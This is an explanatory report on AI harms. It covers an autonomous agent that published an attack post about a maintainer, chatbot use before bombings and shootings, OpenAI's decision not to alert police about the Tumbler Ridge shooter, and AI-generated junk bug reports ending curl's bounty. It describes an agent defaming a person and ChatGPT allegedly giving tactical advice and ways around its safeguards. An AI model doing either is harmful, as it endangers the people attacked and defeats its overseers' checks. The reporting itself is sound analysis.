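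However, the agents in the study rarely scheduled tasks unless their owners told them to, and Rathbun's operator claims to have told it to schedule almost everything. Scheduled tasks also kept failing in the study until an upgrade of OpenClaw on 10 February. An agent with working schedules and an owner who answers every question with "you respond" should act alone much more often than the agents in the study did, so the study only slightly lowers confidence in the operator's story.

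### Tracing an agent to its owner

Shambaugh knew the agent's name, GitHub account and blog, but he could not find out who owned it and had to ask publicly for the owner to contact him. Anyone can run OpenClaw on their own computer without registering. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that many OpenClaw owners used, required only an unverified X account. GitHub allows automated accounts if a person with a valid email address accepts responsibility for them, but The Register noted that GitHub does not specify whether that person must answer complaints. The Register wrote to the Gmail address linked to the agent's account and had received no reply when it published its story.

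The model providers might have noticed what the agent was doing, but the operator made that harder by switching between models from several companies so that no single company could see all of its activity. An operator who uses only open-weight models on a home computer avoids this monitoring altogether.

Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down and that finding the computer behind one was impossible in practice, but both claims are a little too strong. GitHub hosted the agent's account and blog and could have removed both, although the operator could have set the agent up again elsewhere. Police investigating a serious crime could also demand records from Google and GitHub, much as the FBI did to find Florence. But one insulting blog post is unlikely to justify that effort, and a victim would have to go to court to demand such records.

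It is also unclear what an owner would be liable for once identified. Another of Shambaugh's readers pointed out that blackmail requires intent, so a person who only told an agent to contribute code might escape punishment if the agent blackmailed someone. Earlier complaints of defamation by AI are of limited use as precedents. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in bribery. That dispute concerned answers a company's chatbot gave to its users, whereas Rathbun published its claims on a public site that its operator had told it to create.

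Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable and let others trace their owners, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a similar case in *Governing AI Agents*. He argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may not work on software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable for them. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative that treats agent identity as a priority.

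Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has suggested starting from social norms. He told MIT Technology Review that using an agent is like walking a dog in public, and that owners should let the dog off the lead only if it is well behaved and reliably obeys. By that standard, Rathbun's operator was at fault even if they never wanted the attack, because they let an untested agent answer strangers unsupervised.

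Norms and identification would work best on careless owners, who have no particular reason to hide. If GitHub had required a working contact for every automated account, Shambaugh could have reached the operator on the first day instead of waiting almost a week. A stalker who wanted an agent to harass someone would give a false contact or use a site that didn't require one. Liability has the same weakness, since a court has to know who the operator is.

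How urgent these measures are depends partly on how often agents attack people. Shambaugh expected to be "just the first", but there is too little evidence to test that. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists no "variants", meaning later incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system. Its editors selected only one related incident, the Ars Technica article, but such databases miss many cases. Willison recalls an earlier episode, in December 2025, when agents in a project called AI Village sent unwanted "acts of kindness" to well-known programmers, which wasted their time but did not attack them.

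## Questions about explosives before the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks

The public usually learns that someone asked a chatbot for harmful information only after an attack, when investigators search the attacker's devices. This happened twice in the United States in 2025, after an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. In both cases, officials disclosed what the attacker had asked about but not what the chatbot replied.

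### The Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025 a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army soldier, had killed himself moments earlier. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged, according to Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). In notes he left, Livelsberger called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country and wrote that he did not intend to hurt anyone else.

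Six days later, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT to plan it, and showed slides of his questions. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) reported that he had asked about explosives, how to set them off, and where he could legally buy guns and other supplies along his route. He had also asked how to buy a phone without giving his personal details. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reported that he asked the chatbot a long list of questions over about an hour. Atkinson's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) dated the questions to the day before he rented the truck, which would be 27 December.

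Tucker's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI* notes that the police did not say what ChatGPT had answered. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned the attacker against harmful or illegal activities. This is a company's brief description of its own product, but in it OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT answered at least some of the questions. When The Verge tried the questions after the attack, ChatGPT still answered them, and the reporter judged that most search methods would turn up the same information. Tom's Hardware wrote that some of the answers had been crucial to the plan, which is hard to assess without seeing them.

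Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer". He thought this was the first incident on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. His department repeated in a 78-page review that Livelsberger had used generative AI to help plan the attack, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025). Livelsberger's use of AI is well established, but the sheriff's remark about the device goes further than anything the police released.

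Livelsberger was a Green Beret, a member of the army's special forces, and had served twice in Afghanistan. He was familiar with weapons, though that doesn't prove he knew how to build a bomb. It is also hard to judge the quality of ChatGPT's help from the result. Kenny Cooper, of the federal agency that investigates explosives, said the blast could have been significantly different. He did not know whether Livelsberger had failed to achieve what he wanted or had backed out of it.

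### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. It damaged buildings several blocks away, and an FBI official said the site was probably the largest bombing scene in Southern California's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent.

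Information about Bartkus's use of AI comes from the case against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying him with chemicals. Park stayed at Bartkus's house from 25 January to 8 February. Three days before Park arrived, and almost four months before the attack, Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. During the visit, the two men spent time in a garage "running experiments".

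The department did not name the application or describe its answers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* also lists the chatbot as unnamed, so there is no developer's account to compare with the official one. The database entry describes both men as using the chatbot, partly to improve the explosive, whereas the department's announcement attributes the research only to Bartkus and does not specify whether it helped him.

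Park died in federal custody a few weeks after his arrest, according to Scripps News' *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*. Because he will not be tried, the charges against him remain allegations, and his lawyers never had the chance to challenge the chat records.

The evidence of what Bartkus could do without a chatbot is much better. *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* (Looft, Margolin and Kofsky, 2025) describes an archived channel that appears to have been his. Its videos went back at least six years, well before ChatGPT's release, and several appear to show tests of homemade explosive devices. Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that he was skilled in assembling such devices and had built rockets for a long time. Park began buying chemicals in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came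 out, according to the Associated Press's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*.

All this makes it unlikely that the attack depended on the chatbot. The chatbot could still have made a smaller contribution, since Bartkus was still asking questions after years of practice, and the experiments with Park began within days of them. If the full conversation showed that he changed his design because of an answer, the chatbot would have helped make the bomb more destructive, even though he could have built one without it.

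### Would a web search have done as well?

Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, says in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that a would-be attacker can find bomb-making information fairly easily without AI. A chatbot may provide more of it faster, but Dass doubts that this would make an attack more successful, because success depends on many other things. An attacker also has to obtain supplies, avoid notice, assemble something that works and go through with it.

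Adam Hadley is the director of Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. He concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but says chatbots make the search faster, easier and more complete. He is more worried that they hold a conversation. Finding a manual is one thing, he told DW, but it is "quite another to have a bomb-making coach".

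Of the claims in Hadley's reply, the one about speed has the most direct support. In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as attackers. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO cautioned that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its staff were also professional investigators who could judge which answers made sense, so someone without that skill might not get as far.

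Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also explain a passage that the user does not understand. If he describes a failed attempt, it can explain what went wrong, which would otherwise require an expert willing to help. Dass notes that extremists in conflict zones used to coach sympathisers abroad through social media, and that some lone attackers now turn to AI for that support.

The best evidence of this kind of help comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. *The handler was the app*, by dexteringram, says the study draws on 57 interviews with 27 people. The former members said that the groups had specialised units and internal training for using AI, and that it had helped them plan attacks and fix problems with weapons, ADF Magazine reported. "We used it a lot," one of them said. These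 are recollections, and a former member cannot easily know how an attack would have gone without the chatbot. But people who have had help from both a chatbot and an experienced comrade are better placed than most to compare the two.

Chatbots also have drawbacks for an attacker. They can present wrong answers as certain, which is dangerous when the subject is explosives, and they may refuse to answer. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and judged that 32% of the requests produced usable information, though the models refused questions about explosives around 80% of the time. Some summaries wrongly report the 32% as a third of the models. The test did not measure how much of the same information a search engine would have returned.

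Neither of the 2025 attackers fits the idea of a coached beginner very well. Livelsberger spent an hour asking about laws, shops and phones, which looks more like searching than being coached. Bartkus had years of practice and could turn to Park, who came to stay for two weeks. If chatbots make an important difference, it is more likely to be for someone with no training and nobody to ask.

### Trials with novices

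Nobody has published a trial in which novices try to build bombs. The best controlled evidence comes from biology, where researchers can replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the main studies of this kind. The table below lists four of them, including an early one from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

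| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack on paper | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

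The studies that found no clear effect are weaker evidence of safety than they look. RAND compared teams that had a chatbot and the web with teams that had only the web, and reported a p-value of 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 64% of the time. But RAND tested so few teams that it could easily have missed a real benefit. A trial with eight people could miss one even more easily.

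Hong and colleagues ran a much more careful trial. They registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned people to work with or without chatbots, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. But only about four people with chatbots and five without finished the core tasks. Even if chatbots had doubled the success rate, the result would have been roughly ten against five, which could still have been chance. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it could not have detected a moderate benefit to the few who succeeded.

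Zhang and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 across their eight sets of problems, so even the low end is a large improvement. In an Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, people also did better with a chatbot, by factors of 2.53 and 1.70. However, the comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists only these ratios, with no test of whether chance could explain them.

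*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller laboratory study, had a result similar to the large one's. People worked through a three-day process to make a harmless protein, using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT, and could start again if they failed. One more person finished in the ChatGPT group than in the internet-only group, a difference too small to mean much.

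Comparing chatbots with web search is also becoming harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that much online text is AI-generated. People in the internet-only group may therefore get help from AI without asking for it, or they may use a chatbot at home. Both would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one. In response, some developers have limited the comparison group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. This shows more clearly what AI adds in total, but it probably overstates what a chatbot adds for someone who would otherwise use a search engine today.

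Applying these findings to explosives takes some guesswork. If the pattern carries over, a chatbot would help a beginner a good deal with understanding and planning but much less with the practical work, leaving him with a better plan than he could carry out. Bartkus, by contrast, already had practical skill and might have gained from a single piece of knowledge. The four trials in the table don't show how much, because none of them tested people with years of practice at the task.

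ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time, and the unnamed chatbot probably helped Bartkus only modestly, if at all. The judgement about Bartkus is less certain because his questions concerned the explosive itself and nobody has published the chatbot's answers. The full conversation would be most useful if investigators compared it with his earlier videos and the remains of his experiments.

### Later plots and attacks

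The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, had identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, according to its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). The count includes violent plots other than bombings. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and said the teenager had allegedly used AI in the potential planning. They kept most details confidential, so it is not clear what the teenager asked or whether the case involved explosives.

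An attacker can also use AI in ways that involve no dangerous information and don't make anyone better at hurting people, such as getting help with a manifesto. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW.

Two reports about explosives lack the official confirmation available for the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. That finding came from Tech Against Terrorism, not Indian officials. In November 2026, a police raid on the home of a "doomsday prepper" led to the evacuation of 80 properties. *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (Talker News, 2026) linked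 the case to ChatGPT in its headline, but only as a question.

More confirmed cases will probably emerge as prosecutions reach court. Security agencies often withhold details of how suspects used AI, but one expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly included chat logs in which suspects asked for bomb-making instructions. Dass expects AI to be involved in more attacks, but not necessarily to increase their number.

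## Chat records before the shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge

Unlike in the Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases, some of the chatbot's answers appear in court files for the shootings at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025 and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's staff had discussed the user's messages months before the Tumbler Ridge attack and decided not to tell the police.

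### What the FSU suspect asked

A gunman killed two people and wounded six on Florida State University's Tallahassee campus. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, was a student there. The exhibits in his case include more than 270 photos and ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*.

Much of what Ikner typed was about himself, including questions about self-worth and not feeling respected. On the morning of the shooting, he expressed suicidal thoughts, then wrote about firearms and how the media cover mass shootings. A few hours before the attack, he asked what had happened to other mass shooters.

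In one exchange, ChatGPT tried to console Ikner, who was upset about a failed attempt to date someone, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said Ikner had also sought advice on guns, ammunition and when more people would be on campus.

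The answer about busy times probably added little, since a student can see for himself when the student union fills up. The answers about guns may have mattered more, depending on what Ikner already knew about the weapon he used.

Each question also had a possible innocent explanation, because students write essays about mass shootings and people ask about guns for many reasons. Together they were a warning, because a man who had talked about suicide that morning was asking about firearms and about a shooting at his own university. OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is more convincing for any one message than for the whole conversation. But even if software had flagged the conversation that morning, an employee would have had only a few hours to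 read it and alert the police, who would then have had to find him.

### Why OpenAI did not tell the police about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were hurt.

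OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because she was describing scenarios involving gun violence. According to the magazine Mother Jones (2026), the safety team grew alarmed and a group of employees debated whether to notify the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, and OpenAI banned the account instead.

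The threshold at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted on the website Seek Your Sounds. OpenAI said it avoided applying its rules too aggressively because doing so can cause distress, for example when police turn up at a user's home.

A threat can be credible without being imminent. Someone who seriously intends to kill people next year doesn't meet the requirement of imminence, although the police would have far more time to act than if they heard about it on the day. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was about to happen in June. If so, the employees applied the rule correctly, and the problem was that the rule required a threat to be imminent.

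The people suing OpenAI allege that its global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled staff who recommended alerting the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. Court filings that became public in December also describe internal warnings (McQue, 2026, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*). The company's internal messages from June 2025 would show whether its leaders argued about the threshold for alerting the police or about its reputation.

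Van Rootselaar used a second account to get past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning to ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered the account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). This is a general weakness of banning a dangerous user without telling anyone, because the person still has the same intentions and the company can no longer connect what they type under a new account to what it already knows about them.

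OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. It had already scheduled a meeting with British Columbian officials for the day after the attack, and the province says the company did not mention its concerns about the shooter there. OpenAI asked for the RCMP's contact details the day after the meeting. Whether it should have raised its concerns at the meeting depends on when its staff connected the suspect to the banned account.

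### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, announced "immediate steps". OpenAI also said that, under policy changes it had already made, it would have sent Van Rootselaar's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company promised further measures to satisfy the Canadian government.

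That assurance means less than it seems to, because any company can write a rule that catches a case it already knows about. A better measure would be how many other accounts OpenAI now refers to the police and how many of their users turn out to be dangerous.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

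### What ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar

The most serious claims about ChatGPT's answers first appeared in two Mother Jones articles in the autumn of 2026. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) says the first article reported that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar tactical advice about mass killings and told her how to get round its safeguards. The second said that ChatGPT had praised a weapon accessory she had made and suggested improvements. The magazine did not name its sources, but the judge's later order gives the reports some support, since it allowed the parties to black out "tactical advice and operational guidance" about explosives and other weapons.

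OpenAI has accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Both sides could be right. If ChatGPT had refused 95% of her dangerous prompts, 1,800 refusals would still leave about 95 answers, and an attacker may need only one useful answer.

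The 1,800 refusals also help the plaintiffs in one respect. Each one meant that the model, or a filter around it, had rejected a prompt as unacceptable. Few ordinary users can have nearly that many, so a simple count should have alerted an employee to the account. The damage to OpenAI depends on how many of the refusals came from the second account, which nobody at the company had linked to her.

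The plaintiffs also say that changes to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she received a series of safer answers, complained about the new version and said she would use another company's model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. If that is correct, ChatGPT probably played a smaller part in the last months before the attack, though she could still have used its earlier answers. It would also mean that she moved to a different chatbot because of stricter safeguards, and that chatbot's records might matter just as much.

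Chatbots answered some dangerous requests in tests by Tech Against Terrorism and GAO, which makes it more plausible that Van Rootselaar received such answers. However, refusal rates across many separate requests don't show how a model responds to one unhappy teenager over many months, especially as safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A closer test would have actors play a troubled user for weeks, and would record both the chatbot's answers and whether any employee noticed.

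### The argument over a duty to warn

American law generally does not require people to report that a stranger may commit a crime. Psychotherapists are an exception in many states. The best-known ruling is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A man had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

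In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a therapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". A therapist knows the patient's name and history and is trained to judge how serious a threat is, whereas OpenAI may have only an email address and some disturbing text, which could be fiction.

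The requirement of an identifiable victim could be an even bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs. The scenarios that led to the ban reportedly concerned a well-known shopping mall, not the school in Tumbler Ridge. A therapist who had heard the same scenarios might not have had a duty to warn anyone either.

The moral case for reporting does not depend on that legal test. OpenAI had information that the police lacked, and passing it on would have taken little effort. Its own employees were worried enough to debate whether to do so. According to the judge, Van Rootselaar had also identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, which makes it harder to argue that the ban was enough. The police would not have learned from a report where or when she would attack. They could have visited her, spoken to her family and asked about guns in the house, though nobody can know whether that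 would have prevented the attack.

Privacy is one reason for caution. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and violent fantasies because they think nobody is reading. OpenAI can refer a threat to the police only if it scans conversations and has people read some of them, and some users object to that. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for doing too little about chats it had read.

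Reporting could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone who is suicidal or frightened by their own thoughts may stop mentioning them if that could lead to a police visit. The company would also lose messages that might have revealed a real attacker. How many people would be put off is unknown, and probably depends on whether users expect a report after one dark remark or only after detailed plans.

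The remaining objection is false alarms. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and that 100 of them will carry out a serious attack. Software flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, or 90 attackers and about 100,000 other people. Employees then read the flagged conversations and decide which ones to send to the police. With a strict threshold, they report 80% of the flagged attackers and 2% of the other flagged people. With a looser threshold, they report 90% and 20%.

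| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 72 | 81 |
| Other people reported | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of reports that concern an attacker | 1 in 29 | 1 in 248 |

The looser threshold leads to reports on nine more attackers and 18,000 more people who would never have hurt anyone. If police visits prevent one attack in four, the extra reports prevent about two. Some people would accept 9,000 needless visits to stop one school shooting. Others would point out that police visits to people in distress sometimes end badly, and that officers who receive hundreds of useless reports will take the next one less seriously.

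Human review matters a great deal because only about one alert in 1,100 would concern an attacker if the software alerted the police directly. According to PBS, the plaintiffs in one lawsuit over the FSU shooting argue that ChatGPT should have had a way "to let someone know" that the police might need to investigate. That proposal is much more practical if the alerts go to a trained employee rather than to the local police.

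False alarms are a weaker argument against reporting Van Rootselaar in particular. By the time OpenAI's leaders made their decision, the software had flagged her account and a group of employees had reviewed it and become alarmed. Those two steps remove most false alarms. OpenAI could have reported accounts like hers without sending the police every violent story that its software flags. Based on public information, not reporting her looks like a mistake, although the conversations from June 2025 may have seemed more ambiguous to people who did not know what came next.

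OpenAI also had options between a ban and a looser threshold for everyone. It could drop the requirement that harm be imminent but keep a high standard for credibility. It could also review a case again when a banned user returns, since opening a second account after a ban for violent content is much rarer than posting violent content. Both options depend on recognising the user, which OpenAI failed to do here.

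### Lawsuits and investigations as of December 2026

Students and staff from the school filed 30 lawsuits in early September, adding to seven by victims' families that were already before a federal court in Northern California (*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, Chiang, 2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, The Canadian Press, 2026). The province sued on 21 September. OpenAI now faces more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, including the stalking victim's (*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré, 2026).

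*OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that any case over the shooting belongs in British Columbia. OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn police became public on 7 December, weeks after it filed the motion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had this duty.

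On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the quoted conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law restricting the disclosure of electronic communications. The judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the plaintiffs to publish their amended complaints on 8 December with narrow redactions. The complete logs remain sealed while the parties negotiate, so outsiders cannot check either side's account of the conversations as a whole.

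In Florida, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors demanded the company's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting past, present or future crimes. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of such a case, since a person who answers a question is guilty of helping a murderer only if they knew something of what he intended.

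Uthmeier has also sued OpenAI, according to 100.7 WFLA's *AI Report* (2026). In August, a survivor of the FSU shooting sued the company and more than a dozen of its affiliates in federal court, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Texas then filed a broader suit under consumer protection law, over harmful advice and a design it says is addictive to children.

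In Canada, the RCMP was still investigating the shooting in the autumn and said every company it had asked for records had complied. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked the federal government in September to amend the Criminal Code so that courts could more easily hold AI companies and their staff accountable. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, suggested that a new offence could cover recklessness, or knowledge that a program was capable of counselling a crime. Such a law would address what chatbots tell users, but would not by itself require companies to report users' messages to the police.

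## Invalid vulnerability reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

One of the most detailed records of wasted effort comes from curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in about 30 billion places, including phones, cars and televisions. He has written about AI-generated security reports since January 2024. The reports have since gone from mostly worthless to mostly accurate, and his team's workload has kept growing.

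### What a bug bounty is and why it attracts weak reports

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw, or vulnerability, in software. curl began its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes, and a separate fund paid the rewards. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

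The money also attracts what Stenberg calls "luck seekers", who run a simple scanner over the code and forward whatever it finds. He wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that they had never caused much trouble, because the team could dismiss their reports quickly. Of the 415 reports curl had received by then, 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the other 274 were neither.

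Chatbots made worthless reports look much more credible. On 28 December 2023 a user reported a memory error in one of curl's newer features, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times within 19 minutes and could not find the error. He asked the user where it was, got more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon. In May 2025 another user sent fake output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The function identified as the source of the problem did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted that he had spent far too much time on the report.

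### The arithmetic for a small team

In July 2025 curl's security team had seven members. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours each. One report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total. The figures below assume 3.5 hours per report, based on 3.5 people spending one hour each.

At that rate, the average of two reports a week in the first half of 2025 would take seven hours a week, and the eight reports that arrived in the week before Stenberg's post would take 28. Shared equally, 28 hours is four hours for each member. Stenberg wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

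The share of reports that are valid matters as much as the total number. The team spends about 23 hours checking reports for each real flaw it finds if 15% are valid, and 70 hours if only 5% are.

Sending a report takes far less effort than checking one. Suppose a careless reporter needs two minutes to generate and send a report, and one report in 200 earns the minimum reward of $500. The reporter would then make an average of $2.50 per report, or $75 an hour. The curl team would need 105 hours to check the 30 reports sent in that hour.

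In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk, Stenberg quotes a larger example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Someone who scans curl pays only for the scan, whereas a company that scans its own software also pays for the checking, so it has a reason to scan less or filter the results first.

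### Why the countermeasures failed

*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the share of submissions the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. The decline began slowly in the second half of 2024 and became much worse in 2025. AI was probably not the only cause. By July 2025 Stenberg classed about a fifth of the year's reports as AI-generated junk, and he could not tell whether AI had written many of the other bad ones. He also thought people were trying harder to present trivial problems as critical.

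Stenberg first tried requiring everyone who reported a flaw, from May 2025, to declare whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood their own report. Willison (2025) reproduced the announcement, in which Stenberg said curl had never received a valid report made with AI help. The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to AI use, since an honest answer only brought them extra work.

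Stenberg also banned people who sent junk reports, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but this matters little to someone who has no reputation yet. He then tried to deter senders by publicly ridiculing the worst reports in a published list. This put off some people, but not enough. Many of the senders believed that a chatbot had found a serious flaw and that they were helping, so they had no reason to expect ridicule.

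Several people suggested a small fee that curl would refund for valid reports. With the numbers assumed above, a $10 fee would turn the careless reporter's average gain of $2.50 into a loss of about $7.45. A skilled researcher whose reports were valid half the time would lose an average of $5 per report in fees, against average earnings of at least $250. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and because some people with real findings would not or could not pay. The extra work is a matter of convenience, but missing real findings is a serious problem for a program that so many people depend on.

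At the time, curl had less trouble with code that strangers proposed than with vulnerability reports. About 200 automated jobs test each change, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. No comparable test can show whether odd behaviour is a security risk, so a person has to judge each report.

In January 2026 the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg announced that month that the bounty would end, and payments stopped on 31 January. In almost seven years it had paid out just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, which was cheap for flaws in such widely used software. The rewards had become a small burden compared with the time volunteers spent on the other reports.

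### Whether money was the cause

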